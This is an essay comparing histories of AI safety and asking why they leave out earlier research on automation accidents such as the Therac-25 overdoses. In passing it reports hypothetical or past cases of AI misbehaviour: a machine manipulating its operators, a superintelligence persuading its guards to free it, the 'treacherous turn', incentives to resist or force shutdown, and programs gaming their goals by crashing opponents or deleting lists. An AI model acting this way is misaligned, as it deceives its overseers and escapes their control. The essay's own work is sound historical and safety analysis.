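# How histories of AI safety have treated earlier writing on automation accidents

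## Accident research, AI safety and the uses of a field's history

AI safety is a research field and a community of people trying to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape after 2000, by which time engineers, psychologists and sociologists had spent half a century studying how automated and computer-controlled systems fail and hurt people. Because this earlier work spans several disciplines, "automation-safety literature" is a convenient name for it.

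Most histories of AI safety leave out earlier research on automation accidents. They begin with the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined machines evolving past their makers, and go on to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They then cover the online futurist groups of the 1990s and two writers who shaped the field, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. An account of this sort is a field history, whether it is a timeline, a book or an introductory paragraph. Its author needs an inclusion rule, which is a stated or implied test for deciding which earlier works belong. The works that pass this test make up the field's genealogy. Explaining why accident research is so rarely included, and deciding whether it should be, involves examining both bodies of work and how people write the history of their own fields.

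### What the accident researchers explained

Reliability engineering developed in the 1950s around American military electronics, whose vacuum tubes kept burning out. Reliability is the probability that a component or system performs its specified function for a given time. If failures are independent, the probabilities multiply. A device that needs all of its 100 parts, each with a 0.99 chance of lasting the mission, has a 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, chance of lasting it. If two such parts are installed so that either is enough, the chance of losing their function falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. These calculations don't hold when failures are linked. A shared power supply can take out both parts at once, and two copies of a program contain the same bug.

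System safety came out of the American missile programmes of the same period, and its best-known proponent is the computer scientist Nancy Leveson. Engineers in this discipline treat an accident as the product of a whole system, including people and organisations, and try to control hazards at that level. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are at their worst. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the definition is useful because designers have some power to rule out such states, and can turn each one into a constraint on how people build or run the system. Dobbe's first lesson from Leveson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, since accidents can happen when every component has worked as specified.

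*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a compact account of how automation affects operators. It comes from human-factors research, the study of people working with machines. Bainbridge argues that designers who see operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills decay without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring is a beginner again when the process goes wrong and needs a better-than-average operator. That operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to build up.

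Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge's most awkward point is that when a computer decides faster than people and weighs more factors, no operator can check its decisions in real time, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand. AI safety researchers now work on a similar difficulty under the name "scalable oversight", though Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks.

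The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the industry retrained its staff and improved its equipment. Perrow called these changes useful but minor in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. *Normal Accidents* (1984) gave the general theory, which classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions may be linear, so that people can foresee them, or complex, so that small failures combine in ways nobody expected. Coupling may be loose, with slack and substitutes, or tight, so that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one. Perrow held that a serious accident is to be expected sooner or later in a system that is both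 complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, and called it a normal accident. "Normal" refers to the character of the system, not to how often accidents happen.

Perrow concluded from this theory that extra warnings and safeguards may create new kinds of accident, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. System-safety engineers do not share Perrow's fatalism, since their method assumes that designers can remove or contain hazards. Perrow also accepted that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The automation-safety literature therefore contains no single doctrine that AI safety could have adopted or rejected.

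People in computing also kept a record of the field's failures. In 1985 Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, began moderating the RISKS Digest, an online forum where readers report and discuss harm and near-harm from computers. It contains more case reports than theory. Any explanation it offers comes from the accumulated cases, which show the same few mistakes recurring in banks, hospitals, telephone networks and aircraft.

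### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents, a case from this literature, illustrate most of these ideas. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, and it draws on lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

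The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop the beam if something is out of place. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection. A single programmer had written that software over several years, reusing routines from older machines. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

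Some of the program's tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so an operator's keystrokes within a very short window could leave the machine in a dangerous state. The beam was then too intense for the instruments that measured the dose, and they showed a low reading. When a patient in Georgia complained in June 1985 that the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible, and AECL's engineers later told the hospital's physicist much the same. After an overdose in Ontario that July, the company blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The following March, a clinic in Tyler, Texas, reported another overdose. AECL told the clinic that an overdose was impossible and that no accidents had happened before, and suggested an electrical problem in the building. The clinic found no such problem and put the machine back into service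 on 7 April 1986, and it overdosed a second patient four days later.

Leveson and Turner thought it nearly useless to blame the Therac-25 deaths on a bug, because complex software always has another bug, and fixing each one as it was found did not make the machine safe. They counted the missing interlocks, the unfounded risk figures and the company's failure to follow up complaints as causes alongside the programming. Their best evidence is the older Therac-20, which contained the same error that led to the Tyler deaths. They point out that its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. Nobody had noticed the bug in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents.

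### AI safety and the word "alignment"

AI safety has different institutions from accident research and mostly different fears. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed it for several years, compiled some of the field's histories. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Related centres opened at Cambridge and in the United States in the 2010s. By then the work was moving into companies that build AI, including DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Governments and companies also use "AI safety" more broadly, for anything from biased software to criminal misuse.

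Concern about existential risk long held the narrower field together. The term means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The field's central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Yudkowsky had earlier written about "Friendly AI". The term "alignment" spread from about 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell was writing about "value alignment" and MIRI about aligning superintelligent machines with human interests.

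Reliability, safety and alignment are different properties, but they are easy to confuse. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ran for thousands of hours without an accident, so its software looked reliable on a simple count of failures, but the machine was unsafe. The Therac-20 shared a dangerous software error, but its interlocks protected patients. If a hospital trained an AI system to choose doses that made tumours look as small as possible on the next scan, the system might choose doses that did this but also destroyed the healthy tissue around the tumour. Every component would have worked, and the system would have done exactly what its training rewarded, but it would be misaligned because the doctors wanted the patients to live. A hardware limit on the dose would still keep patients safe. The distinctive worry in AI safety is that a system could be capable enough to get round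 the limit, for example by persuading a technician to raise it.

An engineer in Leveson's tradition might find little new in the first half of this story. The hospital asked for the wrong thing, and Leveson and Turner had already observed that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements rather than in the code. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They class alignment with fine-tuning and robustness, as an attempt to make one component perform better, and argue that safety depends on the entire system of people, organisations and incentives around it. The definitions are therefore in dispute, and a historian who chooses one partly decides which earlier writers count as the field's predecessors.

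### Why historians distrust the histories that fields write

Scientists have often chosen their field's forerunners to suit themselves. In 1866 a committee of the Prussian Academy of Sciences chose the great chemists whose portraits would decorate Berlin's new laboratory. Meinel (2005), in *Demarcation Debates*, reports that the Frenchman Antoine Lavoisier headed the list of dead chemists, and that after some argument the committee left out Georg Ernst Stahl, the German founder of the phlogiston theory that Lavoisier had overthrown. Two decades earlier the chemist Justus Liebig had dated the science from Henry Cavendish and Joseph Priestley without mentioning Lavoisier. Later textbook writers who believed in atoms started from John Dalton and Amedeo Avogadro, while those who did not could start from others. In Paris in 1868, Adolphe Wurtz opened a dictionary by declaring that chemistry was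 a French science and Lavoisier its founder.

Collini (1988), in *"Discipline History" and "Intellectual History"*, describes "writing history backwards", in which the author starts from the discipline as it now stands, or as one party would like it to stand, and presents past writers as steps towards it, each labelled with a contribution. Rival parties can each choose different predecessors. The results tend to be anachronistic and to show continuity where there was none. Collini accepts that practitioners may have good reasons for going back to old texts, such as building a theory, so long as nobody mistakes the exercise for history. Graham, Lepenies and Weingart (1983), in *Functions and Uses of Disciplinary Histories*, collected essays on geology, psychology, classical philology and other fields. In their epilogue, Graham and colleagues list many purposes that such histories have served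 and conclude that most of them amount to legitimation.

The chemists' case is less damning than it may look, because a genealogy can be both convenient and well founded. Meinel traces Liebig's silence partly to rivalry with a French school that was glorifying Lavoisier, and partly to the fact that the problems that mattered in chemistry by the 1840s, such as molecular structure, owed little to Lavoisier's work. Hermann Kopp, who did date modern chemistry from Lavoisier, had read the primary sources and argued the point carefully.

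The sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls the drawing of such lines boundary-work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he defines it as scientists crediting science with selected characteristics to set it apart from some other activity, in pursuit of authority, resources or autonomy. His main example is John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain and competed for it with the Church and with engineers and mechanics. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he was arguing against the Church. He described it as theoretical, and as a form of culture that needed no practical justification, when he was arguing against engineers and mechanics, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs. The two descriptions are in tension, but Gieryn refuses to accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science really is both empirical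 and theoretical, and Tyndall's interests guided which of these he stressed.

Gieryn's other historical case bears more directly on how to judge a boundary. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists excluded the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. The phrenologists lost a university chair, lecture halls and a place in the scientific societies, and the anatomists kept their authority. The exclusion served the anatomists, but it was also right, because skull bumps do not reveal character and one critic's measurements had already contradicted the phrenologists' claims. So showing that a boundary benefits the people who drew it does not settle whether they drew it in the right place. Comparing AI safety with safety engineering also requires that the same habits occur between specialties inside science. Gieryn expected that they would but did not demonstrate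 it.

There are three main explanations for why histories of AI safety leave out accident researchers, and more than one could be partly true. The first is that alignment is a different problem from preventing accidents, so a history of alignment doesn't have to cover cases like the Therac-25. The second is that the chosen history strengthens the community's identity by giving its members famous forerunners and a cause of their own. The third comes from critics, who argue that AI safety belongs to the older engineering tradition, or should have built on it, and that its histories have obscured this.

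## Histories written by people in the field

Luke Muehlhauser published two histories of AI safety in March 2012, the year after he became director of the Singularity Institute. Both appeared on LessWrong, a group blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. One is a narrative from Samuel Butler to the institute's first strategic plan. The other, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists ideas about dangerous AI by date, from 1863 to 1993. Other insiders have since written book passages, a chapter, a much longer timeline and an account of the field's changing names. Their starting points range from a seventeenth-century legend to the mid-2010s. None of the six histories in the table below includes research on automation accidents.

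### The rule behind the 2012 timeline

The opening paragraph of Muehlhauser's timeline limits it to "significant novel ideas and arguments related to AI as a potential catastrophic risk" and excludes works that deal only with whether AI is possible or when it will arrive. The timeline therefore omits Turing's well-known 1950 paper on machine intelligence but includes his 1951 talk, because in it he expected thinking machines to outstrip people and eventually take control. An idea also has to be new. When readers proposed *The Terminator* and another film, Muehlhauser replied that he could think of no important idea that either had introduced.

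Few of these thirteen dated entries are technical. Four are based on fiction: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) and the novels *Colossus* (1966) and *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), though the 1966 entry also quotes a non-fiction book. Seven are essays, talks or books for general readers, from Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The other two are John von Neumann's lectures on automata and a paper by Good on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, but the passage that Muehlhauser quotes from Good's paper is speculation about the future. Good accounts for three of the thirteen entries, more than anyone else.

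The bibliography has a similar emphasis. Of its 35 items, nine are later works by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, or Muehlhauser and a co-author, and 12 of the other 26 are fiction. The entries and the bibliography both omit Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. They also omit all accident research, although Bainbridge's paper on automation, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and the Therac-25 investigation came out between 1983 and 1993, within the period the timeline covers.

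Muehlhauser started his history differently for academic readers. In a book chapter on whether AI might rapidly improve itself beyond human level, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) begin their list of earlier writers with Turing rather than Butler. Good, von Neumann, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and Vinge follow.

The timeline's entries form an argument when read in order. Butler thought that people were creating their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine. In the late 1940s von Neumann reasoned that simple automata can build only simpler ones, but that above some level of complexity an automaton could build something more capable than itself. In 1959 Good described a runaway version, in which a capable enough machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and the outcome would depend on whether the machines aimed to serve people. In a 1966 book,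 Cade added that rival governments would hand national policy to such machines for fear of falling behind. Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined, because it would think so much faster than its guards that it would find a way to get them to free it.

Good's 1970 article is the entry that deals most with operators, a central subject of the automation-safety literature. Some people had suggested guarding against an "ultraintelligent" machine by being ready to cut its power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. In Good's account, operators fail because a capable machine has influenced them, rather than because their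 skills have faded, as in Bainbridge's.

Muehlhauser heads each entry with the later idea it anticipates. In Williamson's story, robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in everything their owners do and lobotomise those who resist. Muehlhauser files this under "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's name for achieving a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program spreads through computer networks, learns to protect itself and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser files this under "the treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. The book in which Bostrom used these terms had not yet come out when Muehlhauser wrote.

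This is very close to what Collini called writing history backwards, since Muehlhauser selects old stories by whether they match current concepts. But he does so openly, putting the modern label beside the old text, usually with a quotation or a plot summary, so readers can judge the match for themselves. This method makes it easy to miss a writer who worked on a related problem in other terms.

Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, because knowing who first had an idea did not seem to help anyone decide what to do next. Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, replied that assistants had done most of the work. He hoped that an accurate picture of how many people had contributed could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a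 good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but he found none.

These reasons are better than Collini or Graham and colleagues might lead one to expect. Muehlhauser was trying to make the field's heroes look less exceptional, and he opened the timeline by saying that its ideas had not sprung from "a Few Great Men". His failure to find a useful new idea is weak evidence about accident research because he had searched for writing on catastrophe from intelligent machines. Another reader complained that he had left out the sceptics, and Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Readers who suggested additions offered films and further passages from Good and von Neumann, but nobody mentioned industrial or medical accidents. There were only about thirty comments, but they suggest that Muehlhauser's readers defined the subject as he did.

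### Neighbouring fields in the early histories

Muehlhauser's narrative, the companion to the timeline, does cover one neighbouring field, which he groups under the name "machine ethics". From the early 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists had been asking whether machines could have moral value and how to make fairly limited systems behave ethically. They gave this work various names, including artificial morality, computational ethics and robot ethics. Muehlhauser names two books that summarise it and reports a "significant communication gap" between machine ethics and writing on AI risk, with one of his own papers as a possible exception.

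Muehlhauser then contrasts machine ethics with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which in his account tackled problems that machine ethicists had mostly left alone, including AI that radically improves itself and AI as an existential risk. He also criticises Yudkowsky for citing hardly any of the relevant earlier work, and gives a long list of works that Yudkowsky could have cited. Muehlhauser was therefore willing to look outside the community and to find fault with its best-known member, but accident research does not appear in his narrative, even as a contrast.

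Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 passage by Minsky that does use the word "accidents". Minsky warned that people who let a servant choose how to carry out a wish expose themselves to "accidents and incidents", because the servant may misinterpret the goal. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, all tales of wishes gone wrong.

The narrative also shows how much a history's contents depend on what the historian is looking for. In 1970, Good called for an association to discuss ultraintelligent machines and the safeguards they would need. Muehlhauser writes that none existed until the Extropy Institute of 1991, a futurist group, or the Singularity Institute of 2000. By then the RISKS Digest had been running for years, but its contributors mostly discussed failures in existing systems. It was therefore not the association Good had asked for, and Muehlhauser's statement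 is fair on its own terms. A history of how people organised to discuss dangerous computers in general would have had to include the Digest.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is aimed at a much larger public and names fewer predecessors. Bostrom mentions that Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the "singularity" popular, then drops the word because of its "techno-utopian connotations". He keeps the idea of an intelligence explosion and suggests that Good might have been the first to state its essentials, in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines. That machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

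After crediting Good, Bostrom criticises nearly everyone else who was working on AI at the time. The pioneers expected machines to match people soon, but most did not consider that machines might surpass people or that their own work might be dangerous. Bostrom finds this astonishing even by the era's "not-so-impressive standards of critical technology assessment". He thus treats the silence about AI as part of a wider weakness in how people then judged new technology, but he does not say who was assessing technology or what they had learned.

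The chapter then covers the history of AI from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College onwards. Systems often fail in this history, but their failures are disappointments that hurt nobody. Early programs could not cope with larger problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s were expensive to maintain, and many AI programs of that style produced nonsense if a programmer had made one slightly wrong assumption. Bostrom is explaining why progress was slow, and he does not discuss what happened when such a program controlled something dangerous.

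Wiener is the hardest figure for these histories to place, because he wrote about both machines' goals and automation. His best-known article on these subjects is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It began as a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, and Wiener opened the speech with Butler's predictions, which are also Muehlhauser's starting point. Wiener warned that people may be too slow to intervene once a fast machine is running, so they should be sure they have given it the purpose they want. His point about speed resembles Bainbridge's worry about monitoring a computer in real time, and his point about purpose is close to alignment.

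Stuart Russell has done much to bring Wiener into histories of AI safety. In a 2016 reply to a critic of *Superintelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that the danger comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. They credited Wiener with stating this problem clearly in 1960. Russell returned to Wiener's 1960 article in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he uses it to illustrate what he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he had asked for. In both works, Wiener appears as an early theorist of badly chosen objectives. His interest in automation, which might have led to a discussion of Bainbridge and the accident researchers, plays a smaller part.

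### Engineering in the later histories

The longest insider history is the *Timeline of AI safety* on Issa Rice's website. It defines AI safety broadly, as the field focused on reducing risks from AI. The first entry is the Golem of Chełm, an artificial man in a story from around 1630 to 1650, who grew out of control and in one version crushed the rabbi who had made him. *Frankenstein* (1818) and Butler come next. The entries continue into 2025 and include hundreds of grants, conferences, newsletters and new organisations.

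Rice's inclusion criteria differ from Muehlhauser's in restricting the kind of writing as well as the subject. For the years before 2000, the timeline aims to cover "important fictional portrayals and scientific speculation related to AI" as fully as possible. An accident investigation is neither fiction nor speculation, so it would be excluded however much it had to do with the risks of computers. The criteria from 2000 onward suit a field that already has a name and funding. They admit notable commentary, the launch of organisations and most AI safety grants from one large funder, Open Philanthropy.

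The timeline has 23 entries before 2000, nine of them fictional. For 1984 and 1985 it includes *The Terminator* and Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire*, but not *Normal Accidents* or the first Therac-25 overdoses. Wiener's 1960 article does have an entry, because people in the field had recognised their own concerns in his work. The reasons given in the entry are that a writer called Jonah Sinick pointed out in 2013 how similar Wiener's points were to Yudkowsky's, and that Dafoe and Russell cited Wiener in 2016.

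Rice's timeline also draws on the earlier ones. Six of the entries before 2000 share a footnote, and one of them repeats Muehlhauser's description of *The Adolescence of P-1* word for word. Two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by Blay Whitby come with a note that MIRI had listed them as earlier work on the topic. Insider histories name the same precursors partly because their compilers read one another. Their agreement about whom to leave out is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a compiler who starts from an earlier list repeats its omissions.

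The most scholarly of these histories is a book chapter by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They limit themselves to "AI existential safety", which means preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction, and they expect such risks mainly from future systems. They describe three eras. Until about 2000, Turing, Good, Vinge and others speculated about the subject, and the chapter mentions Butler, *Frankenstein* and Asimov as background, as earlier expressions of an old fear. During the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason more formally, treating an AI system as an agent that maximises some measure of value. The third era starts shortly after *Superintelligence* in 2014, when the field gained funding and researchers and began to run experiments on real systems.

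As their title suggests, Burden and colleagues tell the story of a field growing up. They call the early speculations "the nascent stirrings of the alignment problem", but they also accept some criticism of them. In their view, the astronomer Martin Rees was perfectly reasonable to compare belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, given how little formal theory or evidence there was. They also show later researchers challenging assumptions from the 2000s, such as the idea that AI progress must come in sudden jumps. But they describe a single sequence, in which speculation becomes theory and theory becomes experiment. The study of automation accidents, which had involved experiments and investigations since the 1950s, has no obvious place in that sequence.

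Neither Wiener nor any accident research appears in the chapter's text or notes. Engineering problems do appear, including the emergency stop, which the two traditions can treat very differently. Burden and colleagues summarise work by Nate Soares and others on a system that pursues a goal and has a shut-down button. If the system values being shut down less than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people pressing the button, and if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to behave so badly that they must press it.

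A system that values shutdown as much as carrying out its plan has a reason to gamble. Suppose it values a safe plan and shutdown at 10 each. It could instead take a risk with equal chances of gaining 30 or losing 10, which also averages 10. If it can force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly, it gets 10 instead of the loss, and its average rises to 20. The interlocks on the Therac-20 did not have this problem, because a radiation machine has no preference about whether its beam is on. Soares and his colleagues were working on a control problem that earlier engineers had not faced, although those engineers knew a good deal about the other ways an emergency stop can fail.

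Burden and colleagues describe several benchmarks, or standard tests, that place learning programs in simple simulated worlds to check whether they explore safely, game their reward or cause side effects. The standard programs of the time did poorly. Burden and colleagues add that the same tests are useful for self-driving cars and other robots that will work around people. In their account, ordinary safety engineering benefits from research on existential risk. They don't suggest that this research might also have benefited from ordinary safety engineering.

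Burden and colleagues use the phrase "automation failures" only once, when quoting a scenario by Paul Christiano about the future. In the scenario, many capable AI systems are running companies, factories and police forces when a local shock causes a few of them to malfunction. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems into conditions they were not trained for, and those systems fail too. Perrow would have recognised this mechanism as tight coupling. Christiano adds an aftermath in which people face powerful systems that seek influence and are too sophisticated to remove. Burden and colleagues present the scenario as an example of failed alignment and do not connect it with earlier work on accidents.

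All of this is consistent with the chapter's own rule, because the chapter is about existential safety and the accident researchers were not writing about human extinction. This defence is weaker for Rice, whose definition of the field refers to risks from AI in general and so would cover a self-driving car crash.

### How "AI safety" and "alignment" changed meaning

Whether accidents belong in a history of AI safety also depends on what the phrase meant at the time. David Krueger, who has long worked on existential risk from AI and was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, describes several changes in its meaning in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. In Krueger's account, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, and the broader name could also cover work such as stopping self-driving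 cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers including Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

The broader name was successful enough that researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to say they worked on AI safety. People who did have that interest then popularised "AI existential safety", the term in Burden and colleagues' chapter, to set themselves apart again. For a while some also distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked this distinction because it assumed that existential risk was far away, and because it grouped car crashes with AI ethics, which was an almost entirely separate field concerned with matters such as fairness and transparency. According to Krueger, "AI safety" is now shorthand for existential safety again, although official documents such as the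 International AI Safety Report still use it for a wider set of concerns.

Krueger is one participant giving an opinion about other people's motives. People worried about superintelligence were also using the phrase "AI safety" before 2015. Muehlhauser used it in 2012, when he called Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics its most popular expression. In 2015 they began to apply it more widely. If Krueger is right about the reason, the field did briefly claim ordinary accidents as part of its subject, but the claim was about current and future systems. Nobody seems to have revised the field's account of its origins to match, and in 2023 Burden and colleagues kept to the narrower subject and to most of the older ancestors.

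Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that "alignment" began as the name of one hard technical problem, how to make an AI system share one's goals so fully that one can safely delegate to it. Most AI researchers thought this problem was unreal or silly until GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a word if the user first typed a few translated examples, but it did not reliably follow plain instructions, because its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Getting it to do what people wanted was clearly a separate task from making it more capable. Researchers called this task alignment too, and the word came to mean little more than getting language models to follow instructions. Meanwhile, people in the field used it for their whole community, or for any technical work to prevent human extinction.

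Krueger thinks that these loose uses make AI look safer than it is, partly because they hide what he calls the assurance problem, the difficulty of telling whether a system really is aligned. A company that describes its model as aligned usually means that the model seems aligned to its own staff. Krueger thinks assurance may be harder than alignment, because developers shape a model by trial and error and do not write its goals down. Safety engineers would recognize the problem from cases such as the Therac-25, for which AECL gave a risk figure without evidence to justify it. Krueger does not draw on that experience, and presents assurance as a problem that people wrongly treat as part of alignment.

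Newcomers to the field still encounter two meanings of "AI safety". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns in *What is AI alignment?* that the term intuitively means preventing accidents with AI, but that many researchers mean something narrower. Readers who have the intuitive meaning in mind will expect these histories to cover accidents, but most of the historians had the narrower meaning in mind.

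### The histories compared

The six accounts differ more in their starting points and rules than in what they leave out. Where an account only implies a rule, the table lists one inferred from the account's choice of material.

| History | Starting point | Inclusion rule | Wiener | Accident research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's narrative (2012) | Butler, 1863 | Implied: growing awareness of AI risk and opportunity, and efforts to respond | Absent | Absent, though machine ethics appears as a neighbouring field |
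| Muehlhauser's timeline (2012) | Butler, 1863 | Stated: new and significant ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, up to 1993 | Absent | Absent |
| Bostrom, opening chapter (2014) | Good, 1965 | Implied: early statements of the intelligence explosion | Not in the main text of the passage on predecessors | Absent from that passage, apart from a remark on poor technology assessment |
| Rice's timeline (entries into 2025) | Golem of Chełm, 1630–1650 | Stated: fiction and scientific speculation before 2000; afterwards organisations, grants and notable commentary | Included for his 1960 article | Absent |
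| Burden and colleagues (2023) | Turing, 1950, with older fiction and Butler as background | Stated: work on AI existential safety | Absent | Absent; "automation failures" occur only in a future scenario |
| Krueger, on the field's names | Around 2015 | Implied: changes in the meaning of "AI safety" and "alignment" | Absent | Absent; car crashes serve as an example of what the broader name covered |

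## Histories written by journalists

Most popular accounts since 2013 tell much the same history as Muehlhauser's, from Turing and Good through the futurists of the 1990s to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Journalists did not have to accept this insiders' definition of the subject. Their readers have never heard of LessWrong but remember plane crashes and reactor accidents, and disasters usually make good stories. Two books take a different approach. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) treats biased software and the risk of extinction as parts of one problem, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) approaches AI through accidents with automated weapons.

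### The New Yorker's two communities

The best-known magazine account, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), appeared in *The New Yorker* a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It profiles Bostrom and includes a short history of the fear of intelligent machines. The history starts with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop and goes on to Asimov's fiction, Turing's 1951 talk, Wiener (whom Muehlhauser's histories had left out) and Good. Khatchadourian also quotes Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop. Simon said that people would need to keep the computer's goals "attuned with our own", but was not convinced that this would be difficult.

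Khatchadourian then explains how AI researchers stopped asking the question. Programs that did well in the laboratory proved useless in everyday situations, so researchers gave up on building a whole mind and worked on separate tasks such as vision and speech. Questions about the consequences of success came to seem "distant, even silly". Outsiders were now free to imagine what the technology might become, and the ones who did were transhumanists, who hoped technology would let people escape ageing and death. Bostrom found them in 1996 through the Extropy Institute's online discussion group.

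This account describes two communities: scientists, who wanted to make devices that worked, and transhumanists, who asked what such devices would ultimately do to the world. Accident researchers studied devices that were already in service and had gone wrong. They belonged to neither community, so the account has no place for them.

The rest of Khatchadourian's history describes how the two groups drew together. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft became president of the main association of AI researchers in 2007 and convened a meeting at Asilomar in California, where most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Good had called many of his own ideas "partly baked", but Horvitz, who had known him, told Khatchadourian that people outside the field were now studying Good's paper like a Bible. Deep learning had made rapid progress by 2015, and after a meeting in Puerto Rico that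 year, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial".

Khatchadourian mentions ordinary accidents only as a rival for researchers' attention. He writes that most researchers who had begun to think about ethics were busy with immediate problems, and he lists "driverless cars running amok" among them. This dismayed Bostrom, who feared that such problems would displace concern for the longer term, though he allowed that it might be useful to build connections between the communities. Khatchadourian doesn't mention that by 2015 engineers had been studying accidents for sixty years.

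### Chivers, Barrat and Piper

Tom Chivers, a British science writer, wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) about the Rationalists, the community around LessWrong. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but could use their atoms for something else. Chivers traces the community to transhumanist email lists of the late 1990s. Aaronson, a computer scientist who is close to the community and appears in the book, says in *Book Review* that Chivers based it on conversations with many leading Rationalists and on their copious online writing. Yudkowsky, he says, agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype.

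Chivers does write about machines going wrong. In *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, an essay for *The Irish Times* about the book, he describes a program that had to win at noughts and crosses against other programs. It learned to play moves billions of squares away from the board. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent a board that size and crashed, so it won by default. Another program, meant to sort lists, deleted them, because an empty list is never out of order. Chivers took both examples from a 2018 paper on programs that improve by a kind of artificial evolution, and he likens them to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which does exactly what Mickey Mouse tells it to do.

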